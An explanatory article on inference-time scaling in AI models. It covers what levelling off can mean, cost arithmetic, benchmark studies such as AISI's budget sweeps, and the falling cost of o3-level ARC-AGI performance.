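# Forecasts of when gains from inference-time scaling will level off

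## What inference-time scaling is and four ways it could level off

Inference-time scaling means giving an AI system more computation for each task to improve its performance. A trained language model can answer a question straight away, or it can first write out pages of working, look things up, check its answer and start again. The longer methods use more computation and, up to a point, give better results. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model whose scores on a hard mathematics test rose steadily with the computation it used per problem, and developers have continued to scale inference since. Published forecasts disagree about how much further the gains can go, partly because people mean different things by "level off".

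### Tokens

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually bill by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model writes its output one token at a time, and each token takes some computation, so people usually measure inference compute (the computation a trained model spends while working on a task) in tokens or dollars.

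The visible answer can be a small part of the token count. Reasoning models also generate hidden reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these on one problem. Twenty thousand tokens is about 15,000 words, and the visible answer may be only one line.

### Paying once and paying every time

A developer has to train a model before anyone can use it, and two stages of training matter here. The first, pre-training, was for a long time the largest. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of human writing.

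Reasoning training comes later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines it in *How far can reasoning models scale?* as a stage of reinforcement learning in which models receive feedback on their solutions to difficult problems. In a typical set-up, the model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which made 16 attempts at every question during this stage. Its accuracy and the length of its answers rose together as training went on. Reasoning training therefore improves what a model can do with a fixed number of tokens and also teaches it to make good use of many more.

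Inference is everything a model does after training. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, has written several of the main analyses of the subject. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time to do the job.

A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every task. If training costs 100 million dollars, it adds ten cents to each task when the model handles a billion tasks, and one cent when it handles ten billion. Inference that costs ten cents per task costs the same at either volume. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, accordingly treats training as a one-off cost and inference as an ongoing cost that does not fall per task as usage grows.

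More pre-training usually raises running costs too, because it goes with a larger model, which costs more to run on every task, as Ord also told 80,000 Hours. An advantage of inference scaling is that the user can choose which tasks get more compute. A user can give a hard mathematics problem a thousand times the tokens of an easy question, whereas a larger model raises the cost of both.

### How to spend more tokens on a task

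The simplest way to scale inference is to have the model reason for longer. OpenAI lets developers choose an effort setting, from "none" or "minimal" up to "max" depending on the model, and some models also have a "pro" mode that does more work per answer and costs correspondingly more. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work.

Another way is a longer chain of actions. An AI agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model reasons about that text before writing the next command. Every round uses tokens. According to Brown's lecture, OpenAI's o1 model worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the company's gold-medal system for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and by 2026 the programs built around models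 kept them working for days or weeks.

The user can also run many attempts in parallel and choose among them. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts. If a program can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts give about a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds, a hundred give 63 percent, and a thousand make success nearly certain. Without such a program, the usual substitute is to take the most common answer. Voting this way helps when the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If one wrong answer comes up in 2 percent of attempts and the right one in 1 percent, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to choose a wrong answer.

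Parallel attempts finish sooner than one long chain of reasoning, but Brown describes them as a less efficient use of compute. The user pays for the discarded attempts as well as the chosen one.

### Four meanings of "level off"

Over much of the range in which models improve, returns are log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, this appears as a straight line, which looks like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such a line means compute must rise exponentially for constant gains. Gains that follow this pattern could level off in four senses.

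A **plateau** is the part of a performance curve where more compute adds almost nothing for a given model. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that current techniques often reach a level that no amount of additional compute can pass, though developers keep finding ways to delay this. Voting, for example, raised the language model Minerva's score on a mathematics test called MATH from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, according to Brown, but the gains ran out before 100 samples. A plateau applies to one model using one method, so it implies little about the next model, which may level off at a higher score. It also differs from a perfect score, where the system can answer every question on the test but its ability may still be growing.

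A **cost limit** is reached when performance is still rising but each further gain costs more than it is worth. This limit depends on the task as much as on the model. Brown asks his audience what they would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such a proof would be worth far more than a spreadsheet. The limit also shifts as computation gets cheaper. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compares measurements of the best performance at any price to Formula 1 racing, because they show what is possible, which may not be practical.

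An **input slowdown** is slower growth in whatever makes each new model better than the last, especially reasoning-training compute. Developers could increase that compute quickly while it was a small part of their total training budget. Once it makes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI adds that hard and varied training problems may run short. Models would keep improving, but more slowly, and nobody could detect the slowdown from a single model's curve.

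A **capacity limit** is a shortage of chips, money or time. Ord calculates that if each task needs 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can serve only 1 percent as many tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Money doesn't readily shorten waiting time, because a model has to write a chain of reasoning in order, and Brown expects the delay to become a bottleneck eventually. Unlike the cost limit, a capacity limit can stop a buyer whose task would easily repay its cost.

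### One model and one 100-dollar task

An invented example shows how these limits can take effect at different times. A model succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time when it uses 10,000 tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 percentage points, until the success rate levels off at 90 percent. A success is worth 100 dollars, a failure is worth nothing, and a million tokens cost 10 dollars. The slope is realistic, since Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly takes reasoning models from about 20 to about 80 percent on a test. The abrupt leveling off is a simplification, because real curves bend gradually near the top.

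| Tokens | Cost | Chance of success | Average value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.10 | 20% | $20.00 | $19.90 |
| 100,000 | $1.00 | 50% | $50.00 | $49.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $10.00 | 80% | $80.00 | $70.00 |
| 1,300,000 | $13.00 | 83.4% | $83.40 | $70.40 |
| 2,150,000 | $21.50 | 90% | $90.00 | $68.50 |

The buyer does best by spending about 13 dollars. Between the first row of the table and the plateau, spending *c* dollars produces an average value of 50 + 30 log₁₀ *c* dollars. The next dollar therefore adds about 13/*c* dollars of value, from 30/(*c* ln 10), which drops below one dollar once *c* passes 13. Continuing to the plateau would raise the score by almost seven more points, but those points would cost more than they are worth. The buyer therefore reaches the cost limit before the plateau, though spending all the way to the plateau would lose less than two dollars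 compared with stopping at 13.

For a task worth $1,000, the same calculation justifies spending $130. That is six times the cost of reaching the plateau, so the buyer reaches the plateau before the cost limit. The same would be true of the $100 task if tokens became ten times cheaper, with no change to the model. Reaching the plateau would still take 2.15 million tokens, but they would cost only $2.15, so the buyer should go all the way to 90 percent.

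Now suppose the buyer needs the answer within an hour and the model writes 100 tokens a second. An hour allows 360,000 tokens, which gives a 67 percent chance of success at both the old and new prices, because time is the limit in both cases. Running several attempts in parallel might help this buyer if there is a reliable way to pick out a good one.

An input slowdown would not change any of these figures for the existing model, but the next model would improve less. If ten times more reasoning training raises the whole curve, including the plateau, by 5 points, a developer that can afford only three times more would raise it by about 2.4 points. The improvement from one model to the next would be about half as large.

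### Which limit each forecast concerns

Epoch AI forecasts a slowdown in inputs, with growth in reasoning-training compute converging with the slower growth of training compute as a whole. Ord also focuses on inputs in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He argues that further large increases in reasoning training will soon be impractical, so later gains would have to come from inference, which has recurring costs.

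Ord's work on the hourly cost of agents concerns the cost limit. The hourly cost is what an agent's work on a task costs divided by the hours a skilled human would need for it. Other forecasts extrapolate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability. These extrapolations build on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. According to Ord, METR raises each model's spending until its performance stops improving, so the extrapolations forecast how high successive models' plateaus will be, without accounting for cost. Emberson and Sevilla's estimate of token supply and demand concerns capacity.

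Statements from the labs vary in the same way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that reinforcement learning for reasoning was still early on its scaling curve, which is a claim about inputs. Brown thinks there is still room to push inference compute much further, which is a claim about plateaus and what buyers will pay.

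## How performance rises with more compute, and where it flattens

A plateau is the simplest of the four limits to look for. A tester holds the model fixed, raises its token budget (the most tokens it may spend on one task) and records the score at each level. When the budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis, most published curves climb at a steady rate and then begin to flatten. Where they flatten depends heavily on the task, the method and the age of the model.

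### What the straight part of the curve costs

The invented model in the 100-dollar example gained 30 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, every 10 points multiplies the cost per task by about 2.15. Raising the score from 70 to 80 percent adds about $5.40, more than raising it from 20 to 70 does. If the score is *s* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*, then the cost is *C* = 10^((*s* − *a*)/*b*), which grows exponentially with the score.

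In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord contrasted charts of inference scaling with charts of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A straight line on a Moore's law chart means exponential progress, because the vertical axis is logarithmic, but on an inference chart it means exponential spending. Ord considers exponential cost the typical sign of brute force, because costs often rise this way when a system tries the same basic approach over and over. He guessed that OpenAI's o1 did better than brute force but thought the company's published chart couldn't show this.

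He also described three ways inference scaling could improve. Shifting the whole curve to the left would reduce the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which he considers modest progress when compute requirements grow exponentially. A higher plateau or a steeper slope would be a bigger improvement. His example of a steeper slope comes from game-playing programs, where alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. This halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead and so doubles the slope.

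### Why repeated attempts give a straight line

Brute force produces log-linear returns by simple arithmetic. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a single hard problem, like the earlier one with a 1 percent chance per attempt, success goes from unlikely to nearly certain within about two tenfold increases in attempts, so the curve looks more like a step than a slope.

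The problems in a test differ in *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so some take many more attempts to solve than others. Suppose *p* is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 1/10,000, so that a quarter of the problems fall between 1 and 1/10, another quarter between 1/10 and 1/100, and so on. After *k* attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with *p* well above 1/*k* and almost none with *p* well below it. Making ten times as many attempts therefore solves about another quarter of the problems, which adds about 25 points to the score.

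The exact share solved is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over this spread. From about ten attempts until *k* gets near 10,000, it is close to (ln *k* + 0.58)/9.21, where 9.21 is ln 10,000.

| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 31.8% |
| 100 | 56.2% |
| 1,000 | 80.2% |
| 10,000 | 97.6% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 24 points. The gain falls to 17 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, and to about 2 points after that. The curve flattens because few problems remain for additional attempts to solve.

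The slope depends on how widely *p* varies across problems. If *p* ranged over eight orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts would add only about 12 points, but the gains would continue for twice as many orders of magnitude. If a tenth of the problems were impossible for the model, the curve would level off at 90 percent. Testers would struggle to distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones, because a problem with *p* = 1/1,000,000 has only a 1 percent chance of being solved in 10,000 attempts. A plateau in a sampling curve therefore shows that few of the remaining problems have odds within the tested range, but there may be others that the model could solve with more attempts.

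*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives how the spread of problem difficulty shapes the tail of the curve. Once the model solves most problems, the remaining failures shrink in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) if, and under mild assumptions only if, the density of problems near *p* = 0 follows *p*^(*b* − 1). With *b* = 0.5, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts cuts failures to about a third, so the gains taper but never stop. If *p* has a hard floor, as in the table, failures eventually shrink faster than any such power of *k*.

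The result may also help with forecasting, because a tester can estimate the spread of *p* from a modest number of attempts and then calculate the curve at untested budgets. On synthetic data with a known answer, this method estimated the exponent *b* with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the curve itself. Schaeffer and colleagues equate the improvement to using two to four orders of magnitude less inference compute. The method assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't carry over directly to a single long chain of reasoning.

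### The 2024 experiment with repeated sampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this arithmetic by drawing up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models that were small even for 2024. The problems came from school-level and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. The paper measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was correct.

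Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often grew almost log-linearly over several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250, a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43 percent. Other results covered only the slow early part of an S-shaped curve. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 percent on programming contest problems over 10,000 attempts, while models in the Pythia family solved none of those problems with any number of attempts.

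Models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted horizontally. A better model in the family reached the same coverage with fewer attempts, but its curve was no steeper, which Ord considers a modest kind of improvement.

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which one. On MATH, whose word problems have no automatic checker, Brown and colleagues raised a Llama model's coverage from 82.9 percent at 100 attempts to 98.44 percent at 10,000. Over the same range, choosing answers by majority voting or with a second model that rated them improved accuracy at most from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. The selection methods had levelled off while the model was still producing new correct answers.

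### Ord's rule: a hundredfold for 20 to 80 percent

Reasoning models do more than make independent attempts, but their curves have a similar shape. Ord's rule of thumb is that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often raises a score from 20 to 80 percent. This gives the 30 points per tenfold increase used in the 100-dollar example. In the sampling model above, that slope would correspond to problem difficulties spread over about 3.3 orders of magnitude, with the hardest problems solved about once in 2,000 attempts.

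Part of his evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Epoch AI measured its accuracy at different token counts on AIME, a competition exam for American high-school students, and the points fall close to a straight line with the slope the rule requires. He also used ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle test. When he connected each OpenAI reasoning model's results at different effort settings, the lines had roughly the same slope. The rule also matches the o1 chart.

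This rule applies to the steep middle of the curve on tests that reward long reasoning. Ord drew the comparison lines onto existing charts by hand. He notes that some combinations of model, method and test plateau below 80 percent, and that others have a different slope, often a worse one. Extrapolating the rule past 80 percent would also be a mistake, because S-curves flatten as they approach the maximum score of 100 percent.

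### The UK AI Security Institute's budget sweeps

The widest measurements of these curves come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran three generations each of Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests. Each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, or on how many points it had earned if the answer was medical. In the other, it received only an acknowledgment that the answer had been submitted. Models could submit again in both conditions. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary.

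The caps ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per run, counting both input and output. The table below compares the score at the largest budget for which testers usually publish results with the score at the cap, averaged over models and both conditions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Test | Usual budget | Cap | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
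| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench gain looks negligible only because the budget rose by a factor of 1.4, and scores were still climbing by about 9 points per tenfold increase. HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times more tokens, and all six models plateaued within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied by about 11 points in either direction.

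AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a general audience, reports that performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, rose by about 25 percent between 1 and 10 million tokens. AISI doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score, but either way the gain is much larger than those in the table. This is because the table begins at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, by which stage the models had already made most of their gains.

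McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was less than 1 point per tenfold increase. That threshold is a thirtieth of Ord's rate, which makes it a lenient standard for "still rising". By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early and the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, without feedback, five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

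#### Hacking tasks at 50 and 100 million tokens

AISI's cybersecurity tests used larger budgets, with a cap of 50 million tokens. They included 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system to find a hidden string of text. All ten models tested were still improving at the cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes earlier work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. At the cap, an average run cost about 10 dollars and the most expensive cost under 60, which is affordable for a single task but expensive across many tasks and repeats.

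The longest test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens, and three of the five models tested were still making progress at 100 million. The other two had leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, probably lacked the ability to get further. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, probably leveled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

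AISI also suggests that performance curves can be smooth without luck, because longer tasks need more tokens. If a test contains tasks of many lengths, each larger budget brings more of them within reach. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. AISI's preliminary exponent is 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens.

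Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent may use more tokens. It may be completing larger tasks, for which a human would also have charged more, or it may be using more tokens relative to what a human would cost for the same task. Only the second brings a buyer closer to the cost limit. A benchmark curve usually mixes the two, so a tenfold increase in tokens along it need not mean a tenfold increase in cost relative to a human.

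#### Feedback, fresh attempts and newer models

McFadyen and colleagues scored their sweeps generously, giving credit if any submission in a run was correct, even when the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Like the coverage measured in 2024, this counts answers that the model found but might not have chosen. When they scored only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, results fell on most tests, most of all on HealthBench. A reliable checker also helps, though users with open-ended questions usually don't have one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right and 9 points when it didn't.

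Some of the flattening occurred because models began repeating their answers. The testers ended a run when a model gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, between 92 and 100 percent of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way, many with most of their token budget unused. Repeating an answer gives no new chance of a correct one, so extra tokens did not help.

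Starting afresh avoided this on some tests. When the team split the budget of one long run across ten separate runs, the success rate rose by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, again provided that someone can pick out the best answer. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting added about 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to the cap, because each run needed millions of tokens to make progress. The three newest models did better on FrontierMath with one long run.

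Newer models also had steeper curves on some tests, which is one of the improvements Ord had asked for. McFadyen and colleagues compared the models' release order with the number of points each gained per tenfold increase in compute, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two orders match. It was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. With only six models on most tests, these figures indicate little more than a direction, but they count against the idea that developers have merely shifted the same curve toward lower compute.

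### When longer reasoning lowers the score

The AISI curves can't go down, because a run keeps any credit it earns. Experiments that score the final answer sometimes find a decline. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a case in which accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000. The experiment used "Wait & Think More", a method that prompts the model to continue when it would otherwise stop. The result therefore shows that forcing a model past its own stopping point can reduce accuracy, and a model that chooses its own length may avoid much of the decline.

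The point where performance starts to decline also seems to depend on difficulty. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts it at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. A single token limit for a whole test can therefore be too high for some questions and too low for others, which the average score does not show.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning reliably lowers accuracy. As models reasoned for longer, accuracy held up on standard arithmetic tests but fell on some of the five main tasks the team designed to bring out the failure. Because the team designed the tasks for this purpose, the results show that such declines exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. A forecast that gains will level off may therefore be too optimistic for some tasks, on which users would do better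 to stop the reasoning early.

### A plateau in every release period

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) seems to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla is a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He grouped models by the half-year of their release and examined their public results on four tests: AIME, Humanity's Last Exam, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and a test of reasoning over long documents. The results were collected by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. For each half-year, he divided the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens they used, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and joined the averages into a curve.

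The curves were higher for newer periods, but all of them showed diminishing returns, and scores stopped rising or fell beyond some number of tokens. The token budget that gave the best score generally grew from one period to the next, with the long-document test as the main exception. The slopes of the curves showed no consistent trend.

Ruiloba Portilla also examined how far inference can substitute for training. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times more needed 111,300. He puts the exchange at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, although the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. This exchange rate varies by task. Of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger gained five times as much as the smaller per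 tenfold increase in tokens on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller gained more on the tau2-bench test.

Each point on his curves averages different models, so a drop at high token counts may reflect weak, wordy models rather than any one model getting worse with more tokens. The peak budget for each period comes from a single top-scoring run, so one unusual model could shift the trend. He says the data are too sparse to tell whether returns are diminishing less sharply over time for a given amount of training compute.

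Even so, his results are more consistent with AISI's than they first appear, because the two cover very different ranges of compute per task. His token counts are totals for a whole test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens comes to about 8,000 per question if the testers asked each one once. AISI allowed millions of tokens for a single task, and on the tests where gains lasted longest, its agents could run code, see the result and try again. His four tests consist of questions with short answers, and the public runs he used gave no comparable opportunity to check and resubmit.

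The two analyses share one test, Humanity's Last Exam, and their results on it largely agree. Scores for most of the models AISI tested also flattened when the models received no feedback. McFadyen and colleagues capped each stretch of reasoning at 16,000 tokens because earlier work had found that accuracy on this exam peaked at that length. The further gains in their sweeps came from additional submissions and, above all, from telling the models which answers were wrong.

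On FrontierMath, AISI also found that older models flattened at budgets where newer ones kept improving, which matches the pattern Ruiloba Portilla found across release periods. A forecast that inference scaling will level off would therefore need evidence that newer models will soon stop pushing the plateau to higher budgets. Ruiloba Portilla's data can't provide that evidence, partly because they leave out repeated sampling, which added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten attempts.

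## The cost of OpenAI's o3 run on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 OpenAI ran a preview of its o3 model on a test called ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. The score was a record, but people disagreed about what it meant. The dispute was about the cost limit, since almost anyone could have solved the puzzles for a few dollars. Toby Ord estimated that it would take about five years for the same result to become affordable. Later models can be used to check that estimate.

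### Coloured grids with a hidden rule

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two tries at getting every cell right. In one puzzle, red lines act as mirrors and the solver has to draw the reflections of cyan diamonds (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*). Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge.

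Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, solved 77 percent of a public set. Language models did far worse, with GPT-3 scoring zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5 percent in 2024.

### Six attempts and 1,024 attempts

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark, reports o3's results on 100 puzzles that the foundation had kept off the internet. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation tested the model at two levels of compute. o3 solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles with 6 attempts per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute.

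The large run used its extra compute to make more attempts of about the same length. The small run used 33.5 million tokens and the large one 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The attempts evidently ran largely in parallel, since each puzzle took 13.8 minutes in the large run and 1.3 in the small one. OpenAI had not explained how the system settled on an answer, and ARC Prize presumed that some kind of evaluator model guided the search.

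Ord (2025) estimated that each attempt in the large run came to about 137 pages of text, and that the model wrote some 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He added that his ten-year-old could solve these puzzles in about four minutes.

Increasing compute by 2.2 orders of magnitude added 11.8 points, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase. That is around a sixth of the slope in Ord's rule of thumb, so the run was on the upper part of the S-curve, where gains taper. The score had not clearly reached a plateau, but two data points are too few to tell. On 400 public puzzles, the score rose from 82.8 to 91.5 percent. ARC Prize asked outside researchers to study the roughly 9 percent of puzzles still unsolved, which it considered straightforward for people.

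### Three prices for the same tokens

The preview was not for sale, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost of its tokens. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a cost of $6,677 for the small run on the public puzzles, or about $17 each. The 100 unpublished puzzles cost about $20 each. ARC Prize gave no price for the large run at first, but 172 times these per-puzzle amounts is $2,900 to $3,400, and $3,000 became the usual figure.

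In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its cost estimates on the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which raised its estimate for the small run to $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer comparison but still a proxy. Ord inferred that the large run cost about $30,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the basis again, to the price of o3-pro.

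| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 attempts, per puzzle | 1,024 attempts, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $30,000 (Ord's inference) |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first two token prices in the table are cost divided by tokens. The number of tokens never changed, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of price. None of the three figures is what OpenAI spent. ARC Prize's published table still mixes two of the prices. It lists the small run on the public puzzles at $167 per puzzle, which matches the March price. At $80 per million tokens, it would be about $22.

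The cost of having people solve the puzzles is less disputed. ARC Prize paid them roughly $5 per puzzle, and Ord used a figure of $3 for an untrained person.

### Ord's case for a five-year wait

ARC Prize expected costs to improve "quite dramatically" over the following months and years, and advised readers to plan for systems to become competitive with human work fairly soon. Ord was more sceptical in his January 2025 essay for Forethought. He thought many people had misread the jump from 32 percent for o1 to 88 percent for o3 as three months of progress.

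Ord objected that nobody had compared the two models at equal cost. Even the small o3 run used more than ten times the inference compute of o1's lowest setting, and the large run used more than a thousand times as much. With log-linear returns, any model would score higher with that much more compute, so part of o3's gain came from the extra compute. Ord connected each model's results on the chart and thought that o3 probably beat o1 at a given cost, but the data were too sparse to be sure.

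OpenAI had also tuned the preview for the benchmark, which it had not done with o1. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI trained the preview on 75 percent of the public training puzzles and had not released results for a version without that training. Ord later described these as test puzzles, which would be more serious, but they came from a set meant for solvers to learn from, and the reported scores came from different puzzles. His point about the comparison with o1 still holds, because some unknown part of the gain came from the tuning.

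To match the $3 it costs for a person to solve a puzzle, the cost had to fall a thousandfold from $3,000. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that compute got about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together, these would cut the cost about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold drop would take about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). On this view, the performance OpenAI showed in 2024 would be possible at a human price in 2030.

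Ord listed several reasons the estimate could be wrong. Epoch AI's threefold figure was uncertain, and it described training algorithms, which may improve at a different rate from inference algorithms. Nobody knew how many orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement remained, though he guessed more than three. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88 percent at human-level cost in less than six years.

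When ARC Prize raised its estimate in March 2025, Ord pointed out that people had told him the price would soon fall, but it had risen tenfold. At $30,000, the gap to a human was 10,000-fold, which would take 6.6 years to close at his rate of price decline. The small run was now barely above the o1 trend, and he thought the tuning could easily explain the difference. He was more impressed by o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the compute and did break the trend. However, much of the case against o3 relied on o1-pro's price, and the estimate ARC Prize adopted in December 2025 was 7.5 times lower.

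### The price fell within fourteen months

Models first matched the large run in late 2025, and the cost of doing so then fell very quickly. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports 87.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview, at a presumed cost of $44 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, and Vahdati and colleagues report scores and costs for it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

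The cheapest result comes from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the model scored 98 percent on ARC Prize's test at $0.52 per puzzle. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* dates the release to 19 February 2026. Google cited a verified score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at launch, so ARC Prize had already tested the model by then.

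| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Fall from $3,000 | Fall from $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | November 2025 | 87.5% | $44 (presumed) | 68-fold | 680-fold |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 260-fold | 2,600-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 1,600-fold | 16,000-fold |
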